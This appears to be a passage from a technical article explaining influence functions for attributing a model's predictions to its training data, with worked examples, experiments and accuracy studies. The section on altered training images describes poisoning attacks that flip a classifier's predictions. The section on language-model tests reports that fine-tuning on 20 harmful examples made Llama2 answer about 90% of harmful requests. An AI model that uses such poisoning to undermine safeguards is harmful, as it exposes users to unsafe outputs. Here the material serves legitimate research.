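$$\bar H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature is 9 in the direction $(1, 1)$, where both pixels brighten together, and 1 in the direction $(1, -1)$, where one brightens and the other darkens. The two images have the same total brightness but differ in which pixel is brighter. Total brightness contributes $+8$ to their inner product and the difference between the pixels contributes $-2$, so the inner product is 6 and the images look similar. Dividing each contribution by its curvature gives $8/9 - 2/1$, or about $-1.1$. The training data as a whole already largely determines how the model uses total brightness, so the training image mostly changes how the model uses the difference, and that change makes the prediction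 on the test image worse. Koh and Liang found many harmful 7s of this kind among their training images.

### Computing the scores

For a neural network, the obstacle is the inverse Hessian. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, which is already 61 million for a model with 7,840 parameters. Koh and Liang avoid the matrix by multiplying the three parts of the formula in a particular order:

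1. Compute the gradient of the test loss, $v = \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}; w^*)$.
2. Solve for the vector $s = \bar H^{-1}v$, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product.
3. For each training sample, compute its gradient, take the dot product with $s$, and reverse the sign.

Because the Hessian is symmetric, its inverse can be applied to either the test gradient or the training gradients with the same result. Applying it to the test gradient takes only one solve per test input, instead of one for each of the $n$ training samples. Grosse and colleagues count this choice among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

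The second step uses the product $\bar H t$, which can be computed without the individual entries of $\bar H$ because it is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $t$. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, gave an exact procedure that takes about as much computation as a gradient. Koh and Liang describe two ways to get from such products to the inverse.

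The method of conjugate gradients computes $\bar H^{-1}v$ by minimizing the function $\tfrac12 t^{\top}\bar H t - v^{\top}t$, whose gradient $\bar H t - v$ is zero exactly when $t = \bar H^{-1}v$. It chooses the direction of each step so that the step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it reaches the minimum in at most $p$ steps, and a good approximation often takes far fewer. The method requires $\bar H$ to be positive definite, so a Hessian with negative eigenvalues needs damping first.

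Each move of conjugate gradients goes through the whole training set. For large datasets, Koh and Liang prefer a stochastic recursion that they took from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. If all the eigenvalues of $\bar H$ are above 0 and no greater than 1, its inverse is an infinite sum:

$$\bar H^{-1} = I + (I - \bar H) + (I - \bar H)^2 + \cdots$$

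This is the matrix version of the geometric series. (If an eigenvalue is greater than 1, one can scale the loss down, which doesn't move the minimum.) The recursion builds up the sum term by term, using the Hessian of one randomly drawn training sample at each step in place of $\bar H$. Starting from $u_0 = v$, it computes

$$u_j = v + \big(I - \nabla^2 \ell(z_j; w^*)\big)\,u_{j-1},$$

where $z_j$ is the sample drawn at step $j$. On average, $u_j$ equals the first $j+1$ terms of the series applied to $v$.

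This method converges slowly in directions where the loss is flat. In the café example, the average Hessian has eigenvalues of 0.96 for coffee and 0.04 for cake, so if $v$ is 1 in each direction, the correct answers are about 1.04 and 25. With the full Hessian at each step, the coffee value is almost exact after one step, but the cake value is only 9 after ten steps and 24.6 after a hundred.

The second difficulty is noise. If we draw single receipts, each coffee receipt adds 1 to the cake value and each cake receipt resets it to 1. In the long run the value averages 25, but its standard deviation is 24.5, so a single run is unreliable. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the standard deviation to about 8. Koh and Liang average several runs for this reason, and they suggest drawing small batches instead of single samples when the recursion is unstable. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector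 products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) derives the scaling, batch size and number of steps from the trace and largest eigenvalue of a related curvature matrix.

The table compares approximate operation counts, leaving out constant factors. The last column is for 55,000 samples and 7,840 parameters, the size of Koh and Liang's first test.

| Operation | Cost | Example |
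|---|---|---|
| Forming the Hessian | $np^2$ | 3.4 trillion |
| Inverting it | $p^3$ | 480 billion |
| One move of conjugate gradients | $np$ | 430 million |
| Stochastic recursion, $r$ runs of $t$ steps | $rtp$ | 430 million if $rt = n$ |
| Dot products with all training gradients | $np$ | 430 million |

Koh and Liang found that the recursion was accurate with $rt$ on the order of $n$. Scoring the whole training set for one test input then takes about as much computation as a few passes through the data, while leave-one-out retraining would require 55,000 training runs.

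### Comparisons with retraining

In 2017, Koh and Liang first tested the method on a model that met the assumptions of the derivation. They trained a logistic regression to recognize all ten digits in MNIST, with a small penalty on large weights that keeps the training loss strictly convex. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest influence on its loss, and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones, whether they computed the predictions with conjugate gradients or the stochastic recursion.

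The online tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* repeats this comparison with more methods. Exact inversion and conjugate gradients agree almost perfectly with retraining, and the stochastic recursion follows the trend with more scatter. Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian works much worse. In the two-pixel example, both diagonal entries are 5, and using them alone would make the harmful 7 look helpful.

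The 500 images are less than 1% of the training set, and Koh and Liang chose them for their large scores. An influential image that had wrongly received a small score would not be among them. The test is therefore good evidence that large scores are accurate in this model, but weaker evidence that the method finds every influential sample.

Koh and Liang's second test deliberately violated the assumptions. They trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 iterations. It had only 2,616 parameters, so they could retrain it many times. The network had not converged, since another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was also not positive definite. They added damping of 0.01 and computed scores for the 100 most influential training images. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test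 loss was 0.86.

The method should still have some success if training stops before convergence. The gradient of the average loss isn't zero in that case, so the Newton step includes an extra move that continues the training. To first order, that move is the same whichever sample gets the extra weight, so it shifts the predicted effects of all samples by the same amount and leaves the differences between them intact.

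The result is narrower than the correlation suggests. Koh and Liang retrained from the trained weights, for 30,000 steps, so the random choice of starting weights added no noise. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so predictions that were all half the true size could have scored just as well. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, later found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deeper ones. However, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a poor solution for the inverse can make influence functions look less reliable than they are.

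The third test used the hinge loss, which has a corner. A linear support vector machine uses this loss to separate two classes with a straight boundary. The loss is $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is positive for a sample on the correct side and grows with its distance from the boundary. It consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. Koh and Liang first set the derivatives at the corner to zero and computed scores for the task of telling 1s from 7s. The scores greatly overestimated the effects of removing samples. In a real refit, a sample stops affecting the boundary once it passes the corner, but a straight-line approximation doesn't account for how near the corner is.

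They then kept the trained weights and replaced the hinge with a smooth curve for the influence calculation only:

$$\mathrm{SmoothHinge}(s, t) = t\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\big).$$

This curve follows the hinge more closely as $t$ gets smaller. For the 100 most influential samples, the correlation between the predicted effects and those of retraining on the original hinge loss was 0.95 with $t = 0.001$ and still 0.91 with $t = 0.1$. The method can therefore be used with an observable or a loss that has corners, provided a smooth substitute is available.

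### Dogs, fish and altered training images

Two models can give the same correct answer but depend on their training data in very different ways. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that distinguish dogs from fish, both trained on 900 ImageNet photographs of each animal. One was Inception v3, a deep image network, with all layers but the last kept fixed, so training it was equivalent to logistic regression on the network's internal features. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares images by the distance between their raw pixels.

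Both models correctly classified a test photograph of a fish. For the RBF model, a training image's influence fell to nearly zero as its pixel distance from the test image increased. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful, as in a nearest-neighbour search. Inception's influence scores were much less related to pixel distance. Training images of either animal could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful were dogs that looked nothing like the test fish.

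Koh and Liang concluded that Inception had learned the distinctive features of clownfish, while the RBF model matched images superficially. The influence scores clearly show that the two models rely on different training images. The conclusion about clownfish is less secure, because it rests on one test photograph and their own reading of the two most helpful training images for each model.

The same formula can show how to alter a training sample so as to change a prediction. Replacing $z$ with a slightly different image amounts to moving weight from one to the other, so its effect depends on the difference between their gradients. For a very small alteration, the effect of each pixel on the test loss is given by

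$$-\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}; w^*)^{\top}\,\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla_x \nabla_w \ell(z; w^*),$$

where $\nabla_x$ takes the derivative with respect to the pixels. Koh and Liang nudged the pixels of a training image in the direction that raised the test loss, retrained the last layer of Inception, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the changes so small that the altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit picture as the original.

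The model trained on unaltered images classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately, with its own altered training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another experiment, a single altered training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

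These attacks test the scores more severely than the clownfish comparison does, because an attack succeeds only if the retrained model gives the wrong answer. They also depend on flat directions, in which the training data varies little. Koh and Liang observed that the alterations moved the training image in such a direction, so the model could overfit there, and they expected attacks to become harder with more data. There were many flat directions because the last layer had 2,048 features but only 1,800 training images.

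### Finding faulty training data

In another experiment, Koh and Liang introduced a fault into the training data and tried to trace it from the errors it caused. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, with 127 features per patient, to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children were readmissions. A logistic regression trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set.

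Inspecting the model's coefficients didn't reveal the fault, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and scored every training sample's influence on that prediction. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted was strongly helpful, and the other three strongly harmful. Scores for changes to individual features also identified the child marker as an important contributor.

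The children stood out for the same reason as the café's cake receipts. Only four training samples had the child marker, so almost no other samples constrained its coefficient. Koh and Liang knew where the fault was, but someone who didn't would have noticed a gap that large.

The search for the four children started from a wrong prediction. To find mislabelled data without one, Koh and Liang scored each training sample against itself. This self-influence estimates how much the loss on a sample would rise if we removed it from training:

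$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*)^{\top}\,\bar H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

In linear regression, a training sample's self-influence, meaning its influence on its own loss, equals the squared residual times the leverage, so it ranks observations exactly as the first-order version of Cook's distance does. Computing self-influence for the whole training set takes more computation than scoring the set for one test input, because each sample needs its own inverse-Hessian-vector product unless the model is small enough to invert the Hessian directly.

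Koh and Liang tested whether influence functions could help find mislabelled training data, using 4,147 emails that users had labelled as spam or not. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, trained a logistic regression on word counts, and simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting wrong labels. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels and restored accuracy on 1,035 test emails faster than checking in order of training loss or at random. The advantage held over 40 repeats with different labels flipped. Random flips are an easy kind of error to find, though, because they are unrelated to the content of the emails, while real labelling mistakes often cluster in ambiguous or unusual cases.

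Koh and Liang left open whether the method could predict larger changes, such as the effect of removing every patient from one hospital. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) by removing groups of up to a quarter of the training data for logistic regression models. The predicted effects ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually smaller than the actual effects.

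## What influence scores predict in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reaches it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. Deep networks usually violate all three conditions, and each violation affects the score differently.

### Three broken assumptions

If a loss has many minima, the result of a refit depends on where it starts. Suppose the café had only one cake receipt. The fitted price would match it exactly, so the receipt's gradient and its influence would both be zero. If we delete it, nothing in the remaining data determines the price of cake. A refit from the present prices (a warm start) leaves the price of cake unchanged, as the score predicts. A refit from random prices (a cold start) leaves it at its random starting value. Influence scores describe small moves away from the present parameters, so they resemble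 a warm start, while leave-one-out retraining normally means a cold start.

When training stops early, retraining without a sample mixes the effect of deleting it with the effect of training for longer. The effect of longer training isn't exactly the same for every sample, because deleting a sample also removes its curvature from the loss. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive the term for this difference, which is the sample's own Hessian times the change in the parameters that further training would cause. Standard influence scores omit this term on the assumption that the change is small.

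Zero and negative eigenvalues distort the score itself, since the formula divides by the curvature $c$ in each direction. If $c$ is −2, the estimated parameter change has the wrong sign, because the formula solves for a maximum of the loss instead of a minimum. Damping of strength $\lambda$ changes the divisor to $c + \lambda$, so here $\lambda$ must be greater than 2 to correct the sign. In a flat direction, where $c$ is 0, the divisor is $\lambda$ alone. If the café had never sold a cake, a cake receipt 48 cents above the model's price would move that price by 48 cents with a damping of 1 and by 480 cents with a damping of 0.1. The training data has no effect on either number. For coffee, with a curvature of 96, the choice between these two damping values hardly matters.

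### Accuracy in image networks

Koh and Liang had successfully tested their scores against retraining in one small convolutional network. Basu and colleagues examined how far that success extends, starting with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained these networks to convergence on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. For the test flower with the highest loss, they deleted influential training samples one at a time and retrained from the trained weights after each deletion.

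Influence scores predicted the effects of retraining much better with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Weight decay adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping does the same, but only inside the influence calculation, while weight decay also constrains the parameters during retraining. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 with a damping of 0.001.

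Influence estimates were less accurate in larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also reduced accuracy as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew. Basu and colleagues suggest that sharper curvature makes the first-order approximation fail sooner. In one of the deeper networks, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact Hessian with the stochastic recursion reduced accuracy little by comparison, so the solver wasn't the main problem at this scale.

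For each larger network, they chose the test images with the highest and median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations. The small network has about 2,600 parameters and LeNet has 44,000. The numbers in the other networks' names are their layer counts.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
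|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each entry is based on one test image and 40 retrained models, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear on both datasets. Weight decay helps less generally than the Iris result suggests, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

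Accuracy also varies with the test image. In the small network with weight decay, rank correlations for the most influential samples ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Accuracy fell sharply for training images at the 30th percentile of influence, which supports the suspicion that Koh and Liang's tests on top-scoring samples were too favourable. Some of that fall is expected, because those images have similar scores and a little noise in the retraining can change their order.

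On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But the retraining results were unreliable. Training the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data), without removing any images, lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. Removing a single training image should have a far smaller effect. We therefore can't tell from the low correlations whether the influence scores or the retraining results were at fault.

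### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), separated these possible causes. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they computed a chain of models that led from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate, with one change at each step. The distance between the outputs of neighbouring models in the chain measures how much that change contributes to the total disagreement:

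1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained weights instead of the original random ones.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which penalizes distance from the trained weights.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from removing the effect of training for longer.
4. The linearization error comes from replacing the network with a first-order approximation, and its loss with a quadratic one.
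5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately.

For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were close to zero. In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for nearly all the disagreement, and the linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. A two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on newspaper text had a warm-start gap of 57.9, a proximity gap of 30.8, a non-convergence gap of 61.7, a linearization error of 5.0 and a solver error of 3.3.

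The large warm-start gap conflicts with the results of Basu and colleagues, who used warm starts as the ground truth because they had found that cold and warm starts gave similar results. The two papers also differ on network size. Bae and colleagues found no strong relation between depth and any of the five sources, and the linearization error shrank as networks got wider. These findings are compatible with the falling correlations on Iris, since any of the five sources can lower the correlation with retraining.

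### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three sources are differences between procedures. Retraining from scratch, retraining from the current weights and retraining under a penalty each have their own correct result. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the procedure that influence functions approximate, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It can be built in three steps.

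First, replace every training label with the present model's own prediction. The present parameters $w_s$ then fit the training data perfectly, even if training stopped early, so there is no unfinished training to carry on with. Next, change the weight of the chosen sample $z$, using its real label. Finally, add a penalty on distance from $w_s$, so that flat directions don't let the parameters drift. The response is the set of parameters that minimizes

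$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(w, x_i),\, f(w_s, x_i)\big) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\ell(z; w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w - w_s\rVert^2,$$

where $f(w, x_i)$ is the model's prediction for training input $x_i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight, which is $-1/n$ for a deletion. The function $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction has moved from the old one in terms of the training loss. For the café's loss it is half the squared difference between the two predictions.

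Suppose the café stopped fitting when the price of cake was still 24 cents below the average of its four cake receipts. One receipt is 48 cents above that average, so it is 72 cents above the present price. Refitting fully without it raises the price by 8 cents, to 16 cents below the old average. By this measure, the high receipt was holding the price down. With the PBRF and no damping, the other three receipts keep the price near its present value, and removing the high receipt lowers it by $72/3 = 24$ cents. The influence estimate is a fall of $72/4 = 18$ cents, which has the right sign but, as usual, is too small because it keeps the curvature of the deleted receipt.

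An influence score is the first-order approximation to this response. On a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes that three procedures produced. In each pair of numbers, the first is the ordinary correlation and the second is the rank correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
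| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the correlations with either kind of retraining are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations with the PBRF are much higher, though LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 suggests that its Pearson correlation of 0.93 comes mostly from a few large effects. Random deletions are a harder test than deletions of the top-scoring images, which earlier papers used, because most training images have almost no effect on a given prediction.

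Agreement with the PBRF depends partly on settings. Stronger damping keeps the parameters closer to their present values, which makes a first-order approximation more accurate and the problem easier to solve, but it also widens the proximity gap. Damping so heavily that the parameters hardly change could therefore produce near-perfect agreement. The approximation gets worse when many samples are removed at once, because the linearization error rises steeply.

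### Influence as a shift in a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions differently. They still ask how retraining without a sample would change the result, but they treat the result as a probability distribution over trained models. Starting weights and data order are random, so each training run is a single draw from the distribution that the dataset determines. The effect of a sample is the difference between the distributions with and without that sample.

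Removing a sample may shift the average prediction, or leave the average unchanged but make predictions vary more between runs. In a small regression example, one data point had the largest effect on the average prediction at a test input. Its neighbour had only a modest effect on the average, so a conventional influence ranking would overlook it, but removing it made the predictions much more uncertain.

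In this account, leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". Removing one sample from a large dataset shifts the distribution of training outcomes very slightly, while individual runs vary widely. An influence score could therefore give the shift exactly and still correlate poorly with the difference between two runs. If so, averaging over enough runs should restore the correlation. Bae and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect this, because retraining from a cold start and the PBRF are different procedures, however many runs are averaged.

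Mlodozeniec and colleagues support the account with two theorems. One concerns unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through every update of a training run to find how the final parameters depend on a sample's weight. If step sizes shrink suitably and training converges to a local minimum, the result approaches the influence formula plus a term that lies in flat directions and depends on the history of the run. It follows that shifting each trained model by its influence estimate gives an approximate draw from the distribution of models trained without the sample. On a dataset on the strength of concrete, unrolled differentiation and the influence formula reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the term in flat directions contributed very little.

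The other theorem assumes that the probability of training producing a given set of parameters falls exponentially as their loss rises. In the limit where nearly all the probability lies at the lowest loss, the influence formula gives the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one.

Neither theorem requires a single minimum, which is an advance on the original derivation. Both require the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian to stay above a fixed positive level, which probably does not hold for networks whose eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. The first theorem also requires training to converge, and training of large language models usually stops well before that.

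### Tests on language models

Retraining a language model once for each deleted document is impractical, so most tests check whether the top-ranked training examples are of the right kind. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which have about 7 billion parameters each, on mixtures of harmless instructions and 20 harmful ones. Together, the harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama2 answered from 0.24% to about 90%. Li and colleagues then measured how often each method ranked a harmful example as the most influential for a harmful answer.

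When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods were right 82.5% to 95% of the time. When 8% were harmful, they were right 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time for Llama2 and between 10% and 21% of the time for Mistral. Picking at random would be right 8% of the time. Comparing the model's internal activations on the two texts, which needs no gradients, was right at least 96% of the time. In another task, finding training examples of the same type as a query, influence methods scored 94% or more on arithmetic problems but only 27% to 44% on sentences that express emotions.

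Results below chance suggest a systematic bias. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have ranked highest for every query, which is a known weakness of unnormalized influence scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, rescales the scores to prevent this.

Sindlinger and colleagues also rescaled the scores, and they used retraining to establish which examples the scores should identify. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed every sentence they could find with a given grammatical construction, and trained again. They then kept only the test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the retrained model got wrong. The removed sentences must explain these differences, unless training noise does, which a single run per condition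 cannot rule out.

To isolate the construction, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an ungrammatical variant from its influence on the correct sentence. In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target construction for phrases such as "there are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100%. For facts, the best figures were 35% and 26%, depending on the training text.

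Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" even though it contains no reflexive. For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Single mentions are far more common in the training text, so the model may well rely on them. However, an investigator looking for the document that states a fact would usually not find it at the top of the list.

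### What the scores are good for

Sceptics conclude that researchers should look for other methods. Li and colleagues cite approximation errors and uncertain convergence, but their most basic objection is that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects to scores computed from the final model alone, because they do not account for when a sample was used and cannot separate the effects of pretraining (the initial training on general text) from those of fine-tuning. A document that shaped the model early in training can have a gradient near zero in the final model if the model now predicts it easily.

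These objections are strong if the aim is to establish provenance. Someone who wants to pay authors for their contribution to a model, or to decide which documents to delete before the next training run, needs to know what training would have produced without particular documents. The PBRF doesn't measure that, because pushing a trained model away from a sample it has already learned is different from never having trained on it.

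Influence scores can be read as describing how the present model responds to a small change. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* adopts this reading explicitly, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the standard influence function as "inherently a local reweighting analysis". That is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled data. When Bae and colleagues corrupted the labels of 10% of a set of digit images and ranked the images by their PBRF scores, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Ranking by influence scores worked about as well.

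Wei and colleagues tested how well influence functions describe a model's local response, without relying on the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They trained the final model further with and without a sample, then averaged the difference between the two runs over several random orders of the data. This difference measures the final model's sensitivity to the sample, because subtracting one run from the other cancels most of the effect of longer training. Across tabular, image and text data, plain gradient similarity at its best approximated the difference better than influence functions did, but its accuracy decayed as the further training went on, while that of influence functions lasted longer. Influence scores are therefore only approximate even as descriptions of a local response, and the inverse Hessian doesn't always improve them.

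The dispute over leave-one-out accuracy mostly doesn't apply to an input that was never in the training set, because there is nothing to leave out. The PBRF still makes sense, since the sample $z$ can be any input with a loss, and a positive $\varepsilon$ describes a model that fits $z$ slightly better while its predictions on the training data stay nearly the same. If the observable is the loss on a second new input, the response shows whether fitting one helps or harms the other. Further training on the first input could check this directly, with far less compute than training from scratch.

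New inputs make the flat directions more important. The theorems of Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that the sample's gradient has no component in those directions, or that its loss is the same at every global minimum. If a network reaches zero training loss, the second condition holds for every training sample. It need not hold for a new input, whose loss may depend on parameters that the training data left undetermined. Part of the score then depends on the damping $\lambda$, so a high score between two unusual inputs could reflect either a strong shared dependence or a small $\lambda$.

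## Scoring pairs of inputs the model was never trained on

Computing an influence score for two new inputs takes only their gradients and a curvature matrix. Whether the score is meaningful depends on how much of the original derivation relied on training samples.

### The three places where data enter the formula

The influence function is

$$-\,\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

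Data enter the influence function in three places. The curvature data determine the Hessian $H$. The reweighted sample $z$ is the sample whose loss gets extra weight. The measured input supplies the observable $\phi$, which is usually the loss on that input. Koh and Liang wanted to trace predictions to training data, so they took the curvature data and the reweighted sample from the training set. Only their measured input was new to the model.

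The reweighted sample can also be new, because its weight can start at zero and increasing that weight adds the sample to the training set. Koh and Liang relied on this in their attacks, where each altered training image was a new sample. Those attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that the formula can handle additions, at least in a network where only the last layer is trained.

Replacing the curvature data changes what the score measures more. Any dataset with a loss has a Hessian at the trained parameters, and this Hessian determines the penalty on each parameter change. The score therefore describes a model that has to keep performing well on whichever dataset supplies the Hessian, whether that is the training set or another one.

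Suppose the café computes the curvature from 50 new receipts, 48 for coffee and 2 for cake. This halves the curvature, so every score doubles and the ranking stays the same. If it instead uses 50 new coffee receipts and 50 new cake receipts, the ranking changes. A pair of cake receipts that are 10 and 20 cents too high now scores −4 instead of −50, and a pair of coffee receipts with the same errors scores −4 instead of about −2. Held-out data used to compute the curvature therefore need roughly the same mix as the training data for the scores to reflect the same constraints.

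The derivation also assumes that the trained parameters minimize the loss on the curvature data, but this is rarely exactly true when that data is held out. Bae and colleagues avoid this problem in the PBRF by replacing the labels with the model's own predictions.

| Paper | Curvature data | Reweighted sample | Measured input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Training set | Training sample | Test input |
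| Adam and colleagues | Training set | Any input | Any input |
| Keenan and colleagues (main image tests) | Held-out samples | Trusted sample | Incoming input |

On ImageNet, Adam and colleagues used the full training set for the curvature and the same 10,000 validation images in the other two roles. Keenan and colleagues used no training samples in their main tests on image classifiers, because they assume that the person checking a model has no access to its training data. For CIFAR-10, they divided the test set into 2,500 images for the curvature, 2,500 trusted images and 5,000 images to check. They kept the curvature images separate so that the trusted images would be independent of the data that shaped the sampling. In another test, on recognizing inputs unlike the training data, they did use the training set for the curvature.

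Both papers estimate the scores by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how the losses on two inputs vary together. To first order, this covariance is the damped influence function with its sign reversed.

### Adding weight and removing it

In the influence formula, adding a sample and removing one have equal and opposite effects, but the two are less symmetric in a neural network. Adding an outside sample to a trained model avoids the difficulties of leave-one-out retraining because the current parameters are the natural starting point.

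An outside sample starts with zero weight, and it only makes sense to increase it. A negative weight would favor parameters that fit the sample badly, and because a classifier's loss has no upper limit, the total loss might have no minimum. With a positive weight, the sample's gradient shrinks as the model fits it better, so the first-order estimate tends to exaggerate the effect of adding a large weight, as it did for the new observation at $x = 4$ in the five-point regression.

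A large network may fit its training samples so closely that their gradients, and therefore their scores, are close to zero. It usually fits samples from outside the training set less closely, so their gradients are larger. This is one good reason for Keenan and colleagues' requirement that the model must not have been trained on the trusted samples.

### Reading the score as coupling

When the observable is a loss, swapping the reweighted sample and the measured input leaves the score unchanged, so we can treat the score as a property of the pair. We also reverse the sign so that a positive coupling means that fitting one input slightly better would lower the loss on the other.

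In the five-point regression, extra weight on an observation at $x$ with residual $e$ moves the line at $x'$ by

$$e\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{x x'}{10}\right)$$

per unit of weight. For 2 and 4, the bracket equals 1, so the two predictions are strongly coupled. For 1 and −2, it equals 0, because extra weight at 1 makes the line pivot around its height at −2. For 2 and −2, it equals −0.2, so raising the line at one position lowers it slightly at the other.

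Two inputs can share parameters and still have a coupling of zero. The predictions at 1 and −2 both use the intercept and the slope. Changing the intercept shifts both predictions in the same direction, while changing the slope shifts them in opposite directions. For this pair, the two contributions to the coupling cancel exactly.

The symmetry holds only for small weights. If we add a whole observation at $x = 2$ with residual $e$, the line at 4 moves by $e/1.6$, or about $0.63e$. If we add one at 4 with the same residual, the line at 2 moves by only $e/2.8$, or about $0.36e$. The effects differ because an observation at 4 has three times the leverage of one at 2, so the line moves further towards it and its residual shrinks more.

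Adam and colleagues note that the classical formula could also give a symmetric matrix of scores, but argue that this matrix would lack the theoretical support that singular learning theory (the study of models in which many parameter settings give the same function) gives their covariances. The classical matrix does have a clear meaning, as the response to small additions, but in flat directions that meaning depends on the damping. Their preference is therefore reasonable for large networks.

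### True labels and predicted labels

Computing a loss requires a label, and new inputs often lack one. If the model's own prediction is used as the label, the score shows what supports the answer the model actually gives. This may be the better choice even when the true label is available, because a score computed with the true label shows what would help the model get the input right.

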